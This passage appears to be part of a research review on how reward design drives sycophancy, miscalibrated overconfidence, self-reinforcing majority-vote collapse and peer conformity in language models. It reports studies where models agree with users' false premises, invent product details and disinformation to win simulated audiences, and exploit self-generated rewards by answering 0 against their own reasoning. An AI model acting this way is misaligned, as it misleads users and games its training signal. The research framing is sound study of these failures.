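| Rejected answers that agree with the user | 6.4% |
| How often an answer is the chosen one if it alone endorses a user's false premise | 10.6% |
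| How often an answer is the chosen one if it alone endorses a user's true premise | 87.3% |

The data rewarded agreement with users when they were right and penalized it when they were wrong. The pairs also contained no examples of the behavior in the test. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those, both the chosen and rejected answers complied with the user's request.

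Blank and colleagues suggest that the model learned the overall difference between the two writers. In their analysis, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of the large model's probability of writing a given answer to the small model's. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, so the implied reward for giving in on the test questions is about ln 22.5, or 3.1, even though no training pair shows it directly. They trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers, and this logarithm explained 76 percent of the variation in how often those models gave in.

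The contrast between chosen and rejected answers seems to matter. When Blank and colleagues trained the model to imitate only the chosen answers, they got less than half of the increase in agreement. Six other methods that use the contrast raised agreement at least as much as DPO did. The effect also came from many pairs that each contributed a little. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible did not reduce it, and training on about 75,000 randomly selected pairs produced it in full.

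In another large part of the data, an AI judge had chosen among answers from 23 models. Training on this part alone produced less than half of the increase in agreement. Blank and colleagues suspect that it produced any increase because more capable models write better answers and also tend to give in more. If so, choosing answers only for their quality can still increase agreement.

They reject Shapira and colleagues' explanation of the problem's origin, at least for this dataset. But their results are compatible with the amplification theorem, which requires only that the reward favor agreeing answers, whatever the reason. The study provides little evidence about human raters, because model size or an AI judge determined most of the labels. It does show that a developer cannot rule out sycophancy by checking preference data for pairs that reward it.

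### What raters expect of the system

A rater may also judge an answer against what they expected from the system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's beliefs about a system's ability change the preferences they give. Participants compared pairs of simulated driving videos to help improve a self-driving car. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error.

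Beforehand, one group watched the car drive competently, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The group that saw the crash favored the cautious videos more than the group that saw competent driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the third group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Dandekar and colleagues analyzed data from 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and counted only the answers given with the highest confidence.

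The people who saw the crash also described the car's abilities less favorably, which supports the explanation based on beliefs over the possibility that the crash just put them in a cautious mood.

A rater who wants to teach the car well should consider what it will be able to do after training, because a skilled driver can safely take a cliff road that a clumsy one should avoid. In a simulation, an agent had to cross a grid with cliffs while sometimes taking random steps, and the rater could be wrong about how often it did so. At three of the four rates of random steps tested, training worked best when the rater had the rate right. When half the agent's steps were random but the rater assumed only a tenth were, the agent's average return was −10.9, compared with −7.4 when the rater was right.

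Expectations could do more harm when raters grade factual claims. A rater who thinks a system is unreliable may mistake a surprising but correct answer for an error, and would then reward the system for saying what everyone already believes. This would be the opposite of Prendergast and Stole's prediction that boldness looks like a sign of ability. The driving study did not test this possibility because its participants chose between driving styles, not factual claims.

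### A preference for typical text

More direct evidence of a pull toward the expected comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that raters prefer familiar text, partly because people find it easier to process and so tend to judge it truer and better. They model the reward as

score = true usefulness + α × ln(probability of the text under a base model).

The base model's probability measures how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters favor the more typical of two equally useful answers.

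To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Training then narrows the range of answers, and even a small preference for typical text can nearly eliminate the less common of two equally good answers. Among equally useful answers, training raises each starting probability to the power 1 + αβ and rescales. Suppose two one-word answers are equally good, and the base model gives them 80 and 20 percent of the time. With α = 0.57, the common answer's share rises to 90 percent at β = 1 and 98 percent at β = 3. These figures would not carry over to long answers, because Zhang and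 colleagues measured typicality per token, the short piece of text that models process.

This is a kind of conformity, but the evidence mostly concerns the style of answers, not their claims. Zhang and colleagues compared answers that were equally correct, so they did not test whether raters prefer a common error to an unusual truth. Typical text may also be clearer, and a rater who scores it as more helpful for that reason is not biased. If the preference for typical text extends to claims, the answer that Jupiter has the most moons would have an advantage over the correct answer, Saturn, whenever more people write Jupiter, even if the user expresses no opinion.

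Raters may not be the cause when a model gives a narrow range of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have picked evenly among several options, more than 94 percent of their replies were the same one, and attributes this to training models to follow instructions. Narrowing is also not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers vary more than the data they should match.

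Models also seem to keep much of the variety that their usual answers don't show. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for the name of a US state, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers asked for several states with a probability for each, the average probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large body of training text. In creative writing, the same kind of request made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

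### Training to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models simply to win over an audience, whereas the judges in all the studies above were at least supposed to assess quality or accuracy. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by a small OpenAI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

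The table gives results for the second version. The win rate compares the trained model with the same model before training, so 50 percent means no improvement. Another AI model judged how many messages had each problem.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
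| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The problems became more common in five of these six cases. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts also rose for both models. These increases occurred even though the models were prompted to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model mentioned a silicone case that was not in the product description. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

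El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts. That rise is large but starts from a low base, and most of the other increases are modest. For example, Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product in about three more cases per thousand. The paper's abstract pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method, which makes the trade-off look more exact than it is. In Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell while the win rate rose, so winning an audience does not always require more disinformation.

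El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions from Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, which is close to the win rate with simulated audiences. El and Zou tested human preferences only for this task and model.

The audience chose between messages without checking them against the source, so an invented detail could help a message win with no risk of being caught. The models exaggerated in the everyday sense, by saying more than their sources supported. But El and Zou did not train any model on an absolute score for persuasiveness, so the experiment cannot show whether rewarding a model for beating another message does more harm than rewarding it for such a score.

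## Experiments on rewards computed relative to a model's other samples

Forecasting questions isolate the effect of comparison better than sales pitches do. A proper scoring rule gives every stated probability an absolute score, so researchers can train one copy of a model on those scores and another on how each score compares with the scores of the model's other samples. Subtracting the group's average score does no harm, but dividing by the spread of the group's scores can make a model badly overconfident. In other experiments, researchers don't use the true answer and instead reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. This often raises accuracy at first, but after long training the model can end up giving the same answer to every question.

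### How GRPO turns scores into a training signal

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, usually between 4 and 32, and scores each. It subtracts the group's mean from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces the answers whose adjusted score is positive. A tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero, and a cap limits how much one update can change the model.

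An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, so it doesn't need a second model.

Suppose the evidence supports a 70 percent chance of rain, and four samples give forecasts of 60, 70, 70 and 80 percent. Each sample's reward is its negative Brier penalty. If it rains, the rewards are −0.16, −0.09, −0.09 and −0.04. If it stays dry, they are −0.36, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.64. The table shows the training signals these rewards produce, and their averages when it rains 70 percent of the time.

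| Stated chance of rain | Mean subtracted: rain | Dry | Average | Also divided: rain | Dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.065 | +0.135 | −0.005 | −1.52 | +1.36 | −0.66 |
| 70% | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 80% | +0.055 | −0.145 | −0.005 | +1.29 | −1.46 | +0.46 |

When the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the honest report is the only one with a positive average. When it also divides by the standard deviation, the 80 percent report does best by a wide margin. Rewards vary more on dry days (standard deviation 0.099) than on rainy days (0.043), and dividing puts both on the same scale. The heavy penalty for overconfidence on a dry day then no longer outweighs the smaller but more frequent gains on rainy days.

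Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, prove that subtracting the mean is harmless in general. With G samples, a report's average signal is

(1 − 1/G) × (expected score of the report − average expected score of the model's reports).

The factor 1 − 1/G appears because each sample's own score is part of the mean. The factor is the same for every report, so the report with the best expected score, which is the honest one under a proper scoring rule, still gets the strongest signal.

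### How the division shifts the target

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out the effect of the division for questions with any number of outcomes. The next update pushes the model as if the honest probability of outcome k were

shifted target for k = [q_k / (σ_k + ε)] / [sum over all outcomes j of q_j / (σ_j + ε)].

Here q_k is the honest probability of outcome k, σ_k is the standard deviation of the scores that the model's reports would get if k happened, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With this division, the target probability of each outcome is its honest probability divided by the spread of scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the target probabilities sum to one. The target matches the honest probabilities only if all the spreads are equal.

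The formula assumes a very large group in which every sample has the same evidence. It gives the direction of the next update but not where training will end up, because the spreads change as the model changes.

As an illustration, take a yes/no question with a true probability of 0.7, the Brier score, and reports clustered tightly around 0.7. A small change in the report then changes the penalty 7/3 times as much if the answer is no as if it is yes, so the two spreads are in the ratio 7 to 3. The shifted target is

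(0.7/3) / (0.7/3 + 0.3/7) ≈ 0.845.

If training moves the reports to 0.845 and they cluster there, the next target is 0.927, then 0.967. Each round multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the reports keep moving toward 1. In general, the target odds are the honest odds multiplied by the model's current stated odds.

For tightly clustered reports, this multiplication is the same under the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) as under any other smooth proper scoring rule, so switching to another such rule does not remove the problem. A proper rule must make r the best report when the true probability is r, and that requirement fixes the ratio of the two spreads. When the honest probability is 0.5, the honest odds are 1, so the target is the model's current report. Training would then not correct a model that puts a fair coin's chance of heads at 80 percent.

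The distortion can also flatten forecasts. If the true probability is 0.7 but the model's reports cluster around 0.3, the shifted target is 0.5. The reports still move in the right direction. Once they pass 0.5, the target rises above 0.7, so the flattening is temporary on a yes/no question.

With three outcomes, it can last. Suppose candidates A, B and C have true chances of 40, 30 and 30 percent. One sample gives them 42, 28 and 30 percent, and another gives them 38, 32 and 30. The second scores better unless A wins. Its lead is very slight if C wins, and comes from splitting the remaining 70 percent more evenly between A and B. In a group of two, the division turns every lead, however small, into the same signal. The second sample is ahead 60 percent of the time, so training moves probability from A to B until both are at 35 percent.

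Ye and colleagues prove that the division cannot flatten the target if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise, it may sharpen the target, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another.

In a group of two, the reward depends only on which sample scores higher, as in the contests that lead human forecasters to exaggerate. In larger groups, which preserve the relative sizes of the leads, overconfidence instead arises because the division gives the outcomes the wrong weights.

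### Overconfidence in trained forecasters

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the division on a simple artificial forecaster. They created 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. For each category, the forecaster learned to choose a probability between 1 and 99 percent, with the log score as its reward. Standard GRPO drove the forecast to 99 percent in every category with a rate above one half and to 1 percent in every category below it.

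They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of real biology experiments. The model stated the probability that suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The table compares GRPO with three alternatives. One, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the mean reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the answer was yes.

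| Training method | Artificial data: calibration error | Accuracy | Gene experiments: calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50 percent a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The models trained with the division also became worse at ranking questions by likelihood, as expected when a 55 percent chance and a 95 percent chance are both forecast as 99 percent.

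*Uncalibrated Reasoning* explains why the problem reinforces itself. When the reports are scattered evenly between 0 and 1, the spreads under the two outcomes are equal and the division does almost no harm. As the reports gather on one side of 50 percent, the spreads become unequal and the division starts to favor more extreme reports, which make the spreads still more unequal.

In the gene experiments, the GRPO model's validation score began to fall early in training. Bereket and Leskovec still evaluated it at the same late stage as the other models, because they wanted to see where training would lead. A developer who stopped at the best validation score would probably have gotten a less overconfident model.

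Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. It learned to search a dated news archive and then give a probability for each possible outcome of an event. The training set had 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, most of them with more than two possible outcomes. To isolate the effect of the division, Ye and colleagues trained the model with either the Brier score or the log score as the reward, each with and without the division. They tested all four versions on 230 later events at several dates, for a total of 3,188 forecasts each:

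| | Brier reward, divided | Brier reward, not divided | Log reward, divided | Log reward, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty (lower is better) | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Invalid forecasts | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The Brier penalty here adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, so it can be as high as 2. The untrained model's penalty on these events was 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse.

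Part of the difference comes from invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score. Without them, the gap between the two Brier-reward versions shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.04. The gap between the log-reward versions stays at about 0.09, so formatting errors can't be the main cause there.

Ye and colleagues also compared the versions on forecasts that were valid in both. The versions trained without the division still scored significantly better, though accuracy did not differ significantly. The division mostly harmed calibration rather than the model's ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. It made the forecasts too sharp, as expected from the yes/no illustration. The significance tests account for variation among questions but not among training runs, so repeating the training could produce a somewhat different gap.

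Proper scoring rules still differ in how well they work when the division is removed. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five different rules on about 7,000 yes/no questions drawn from the news. All five runs subtracted the group mean but skipped the division. On 965 new questions, training lowered the model's Brier penalty from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173, depending on the rule.

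Calibration varied more. The original model's calibration error was 0.110. Training with the log score reduced it to 0.043 and training with the Brier score to 0.057, but training with a rule that is most sensitive to errors near 50 percent reduced it only to 0.095. The honest report still has the best expected score under that rule, but a model gains little by distinguishing a 10 percent chance from a 2 percent chance. Even with a proper scoring rule, a model may therefore learn honest reporting too slowly for limited training to achieve it.

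The ranking of the rules is uncertain because the main comparison used only one training run per rule, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs, the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run. The study still shows that a model can become better calibrated when its training signal is relative to its other samples, but it does not test the effect of the division, which no run used.

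### Rewards for matching the majority

In the forecasting experiments, the score still depended on what happened. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the reward depends only on the model's own answers. The method, test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. Each sample gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the samples.

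The models trained on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers, and accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 main combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics contest, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The one exception was the same model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

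This is a reward for conformity to the model's own other samples. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, describes the effect on a single question with two possible answers and three samples. If the model gives one of the answers with probability p, the average push toward that answer is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that answers the moon question with Jupiter 60 percent of the time would drift toward always saying Jupiter, and one that does so 40 percent of the time would drift toward always saying Saturn. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for larger groups, showing that the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is correct. The answers then stop varying and no longer reveal any uncertainty, even though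 the model has learned nothing new about the question.

It is therefore puzzling that training helps on hard benchmarks, where the majority answer is often wrong. Zuo and colleagues point out that rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is not. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37 percent of questions, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that most wrong ones didn't match the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward. This only partly explains the improvement, because when the majority answer is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too.

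Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a better explanation. A training step combines many questions into one update to shared parameters. In their measurements, a question's own reward caused less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to that question, and the other questions in the batch caused the rest. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update raised the expected accuracy on 82 percent of them.

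Errors cancel out in this way only if they point in different directions. Wilson and colleagues showed this by corrupting the labels that mark answers correct or incorrect, then comparing the direction of the expected update with that of the update from accurate labels. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they flipped 20 percent of the labels at random, the value was still 1 within the margin of error. It fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. With 31 percent flipped this way, it was below zero, so training would have made the model worse. Errors from majority votes behaved like random ones.

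Majority rewards mostly improved single answers. On MATH-500 problems that were not used in training, they raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from rewards based on an answer key. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, compared with 84.5 percent after training with the answer key. Majority rewards mainly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably, but among the hardest problems, 13 of the 66 that had a wrong majority answer before training had a correct one afterward.

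Wilson and colleagues predict that majority rewards will fail on widely held misconceptions, because those errors follow a common pattern. A model that has learned the misconception about Jupiter and many other popular errors could earn the majority reward on all of them through a single habit of repeating what is popular. Wilson and colleagues tested only mathematics, where most wrong answers are specific to one problem. They trained only a Qwen model, and other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

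### Collapse to one answer

The gains often don't last. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of such methods, reports from work by Shafayat and colleagues that a model can improve at first and then collapse as it learns to exploit its own votes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), they had expected the majority to remain a useful guide as long as it was more accurate than a single answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found a sharp decline in three Qwen models trained on their own majority votes.

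*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from late in training of a model whose final answers no longer matched its own reasoning. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel after deriving the correct result. All its samples agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

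Ding, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training was stable with up to 128 problems, but that models consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. This is odd if the model's answers to each problem merely drift toward the majority answer for that problem.

Ding's explanation is that some changes to a model affect all its answers at once. A preference for the number 0, for example, can earn a reward on any question, so it gets reinforcement from the whole training set. Anything specific to one question gets reinforcement only when that question comes up. The more questions there are, the longer the model takes to settle on a separate answer to each, and the more time the shared preference has to grow. In Ding's mathematical model, collapse begins at roughly

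N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F* / F]),

where N is the number of questions, δ is the size of the initial accidental preference and λ is how strongly that preference affects each answer. F is the value of p(1 − p)(2p − 1) at the model's starting confidence, and F* is the highest value it can take, about 0.096.

Suppose the model initially gives its favored answer to each question 62 percent of the time, with δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Collapse then begins at about 900 questions. If the shared preference affects each answer twice as strongly, collapse begins at about 220. If the model initially gives its favored answers more than 79 percent of the time, the shared preference fades no matter how many questions there are.

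Ding tested the theory by training a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory could rank individual runs by their risk of collapse, but its yes-or-no predictions were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors cancel out does not contradict this, because they studied short runs of about 20 training steps. Even in those runs, the errors from successive steps tended slightly to point in the same direction and accumulated a little faster than random errors would. The sucrose example comes from step 846, by which time a small shared tendency could have grown very large.

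Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, note that detecting a wrong majority generally requires information beyond the votes, so their method deals only with votes that might have gone differently in another set of samples. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside information by using software tools to check answers, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes in every round. Economists' peer-prediction rules also compare speakers with one another, but they are designed to avoid rewarding mere agreement.

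### Rewards for giving different answers

Rewarding a model for varying its answers can counter conformity, but it can also pull the model away from the evidence. Suppose an answer key gives Saturn 1 point and Jupiter 0, and each answer loses its share of the group multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.5, Saturn always scores higher and its share keeps growing. With a weight of 2, Saturn's share stops growing at 75 percent, where both answers score −0.5. If there is no answer key and variety is the only reward, the result is contrarianism, because the model is rewarded for opposing whichever answer is more common. The two answers then settle at 50 percent each, whatever the evidence.

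Ding tried a milder version, which added a bonus to the majority reward. The bonus was higher when the model's answers across the whole batch of questions were spread more evenly over the possible answers. This discouraged the model from giving the same answer to everything, without rewarding it for disagreeing with itself about any one question. In the small Transformer, a large enough bonus stopped the model from favoring one answer overall but did not preserve accuracy. The model could still collapse into a pattern unrelated to the task, using all the possible answers about equally often but assigning them to the wrong questions.

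## Experiments on models that face disagreement

Researchers often test a trained model by showing it a user who objects or a group that gives a different answer, then counting how often the model changes its answer. These tests cannot show which grading rule produced the behavior. Preference training can raise agreement with users, but Yao and colleagues found that models defer to claims in a prompt even before that training. The tests show that conformity extends well beyond agreeing with users, and that attempts to remove it often make models worse at accepting corrections.

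### When following others is rational

Suppose a model's own evidence makes it 80 percent sure that Saturn, not Jupiter, has the most known moons. Other speakers, each independently right 70 percent of the time, all say Jupiter. By Bayes' rule, each of them multiplies the odds on Saturn by 0.3/0.7, so after n speakers

odds on Saturn = 4 × (3/7)ⁿ.

After one speaker disagrees, the model should still be 63 percent sure of Saturn and keep its answer. After two disagree, it should be only 42 percent sure and switch to Jupiter, even though Saturn is correct. A model that starts out 99 percent sure should keep its answer when five speakers disagree and switch at the sixth.

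This assumes the speakers are independent. If the second speaker merely copied the first, the model should stay at 63 percent. Copies of one language model make similar mistakes, so ten of them may deserve little more weight than one.

In most of these experiments the other speakers are always wrong, but the model has no information that would show this. Even a perfect reasoner would give up some correct answers under these conditions, so switching answers is a fault only when the model defers more than the evidence justifies.

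### Conformity to a group

The standard design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Asch's participants went along with the group on about 32 percent of these trials.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's conformity experiment, using questions instead of lines and up to nine fictional participants instead of accomplices. All the models they tested, which came from four families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters, conformed to some degree. When the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead of all giving the same one, the accuracy of the one model tested this way hardly fell, so it was responding to the agreement and not just to a longer prompt. Instruction-tuned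 versions conformed less than base versions, which is hard to explain if later training is the main source of conformity to peers.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions, each with six peers who all gave the same answer. When the peers were wrong, GPT-4o wrongly answered 24 percent of the questions it had gotten right alone, compared with 10 percent for Llama 3.1 405B and 95 percent for the much smaller Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o's figure rose to 38 percent when the peers had answered correctly in five earlier rounds before giving a wrong answer. Some increase is reasonable, since peers with a good record deserve more weight.

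Larger models were generally more independent in Weng and colleagues' tests. But Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found no relation between size and conformity across 23 open models. A model's accuracy when answering alone did predict its conformity on multiple-choice questions. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, models changed 23 percent of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 55 percent on GPQA's science questions. They changed 71 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without offering options.

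Some of the correct multiple-choice answers were lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to give up. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only the correct answers that models had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, the rates at which models gave them up fell to 15 percent on MMLU and 34 percent on GPQA.

Findings conflict on whether confident peers are more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found that they were, but in Hussain and Nielbo's tests a group that claimed certainty was less persuasive than one that simply stated its answer. A group that gave a one-line reason was slightly more persuasive.

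Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, offer clearer evidence of a fault. They showed a model how many peers agreed with its answer and how many disagreed, and it switched more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first. The order carries no information about the question, so it should make no difference. But more switching did not always reduce accuracy, since the combination of formats that produced the most switching also produced the highest group accuracy.

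### The role of uncertainty

Bayes' rule says that an unsure model should switch more readily than a sure one. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4. They first sampled each model's answer to a question 50 or 100 times and computed the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of samples that chose a given option. If every sample is the same, H is 0 bits. An even split between two options gives 1 bit. They then suggested a new, wrong option and asked the model to choose between it and its first answer. The table shows how often the models switched, on average:

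| Questions | Same answer every time (H = 0) | Answers varied (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty explains some of the switching, but less than the paper's title suggests. On the diagnosis questions, the models switched answers 31 percent of the time overall and 29 percent when their answers had never varied.

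Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to alignment training. This goes beyond their evidence because, as they acknowledge, they did not compare the models with versions from before that training. Their main test also used a neutral prompt that asked the model to consider another option, so there was no stated opinion to agree with. When they presented the new option as the belief of the user or an expert, models generally switched more often.

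Models also conform more readily to plausible answers. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with a single peer, the model switched 48 percent of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, and 29 percent of the time when the peer gave the option the model rated least likely.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found a sharper version of this in six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times, which showed which words it used when left alone. It then chose among several words after reading that other participants had all picked one it chose less often. With ten participants, its use of that word rose by:

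- 49 percentage points if the word was one it often wrote anyway
- 30 points if it had never written the word but the meaning was close to its favorite's
- 0 points if the meaning was far from its favorite's

Several words fit each blank, so many of these switches did not reduce accuracy. Doubling the number of participants from five to ten made little difference, which is sensible if the participants are likely to share the same errors. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

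### Herding among models

In the experiments above, researchers wrote the peers' answers. When models work in real groups, each answer can influence the next speaker, so a chance early answer can spread. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by running one experiment on each of 13 models. They copied the design of Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs.

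Each agent had a persona with its own musical taste. It saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended any number of them. In one "world", 1,440 agents did this without seeing anyone else's choices, which gave a measure of each song's appeal. In 16 other worlds, 720 agents went one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Half of these worlds listed the songs in random order and half in order of popularity.

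Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the recommendations in each world departed from the independent ones. On average, the models' departures were about nine times as large as those of the Music Lab participants with random lists, and four times as large with popularity lists.

Stronger models herded less. With random lists, models without extended reasoning departed 2.4 times as far as reasoning models. With popularity lists, they departed 3.2 times as far, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. Models that scored higher on a general index of capability also tended to depart less. These results compare different models, so they don't show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

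The human groups also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. The models showed no consistent improvement, and with popularity lists their average change was close to zero. With popularity lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did in all 13 models. With random lists, the same was true in 12 of the 13.

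The comparison with humans is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues point out. People listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the models read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. An agent that can try only four songs out of 48 has good reason to look at what others recommended, even though no agent earned anything by agreeing. Economists showed in 1992 that even fully rational people can get stuck on a bad choice this way, because once everyone follows the early choices, later choices add no new information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that groups of models can go wrong together, but weaker evidence that each agent gave the others' recommendations too much weight.

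### The cost of resisting pressure

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score against peers who are always wrong, but it would also ignore peers who are right. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured both resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when the group is wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the group is right.

They tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity, all of which required an immediate answer. Every prompt that significantly raised resistance also significantly lowered receptivity. On MMLU, a prompt asking the model to reflect on its answer raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. They wrote another prompt themselves to avoid this problem, telling the model to decide on the merits and to favor neither its own answer nor the majority's. It still raised resistance by 4.9 points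 and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

The moon question shows why this happens. A prompt that urges independence in effect lowers the reliability that the model assigns to other speakers, say from 70 to 60 percent. Two speakers who say Jupiter then leave the odds on Saturn at 4 × (2/3)² ≈ 1.8, so the model correctly keeps Saturn. But if it had started 80 percent sure of Jupiter and two speakers had said Saturn, it would have kept the wrong answer for the same reason. Nothing in the prompt helps the model tell the two cases apart.

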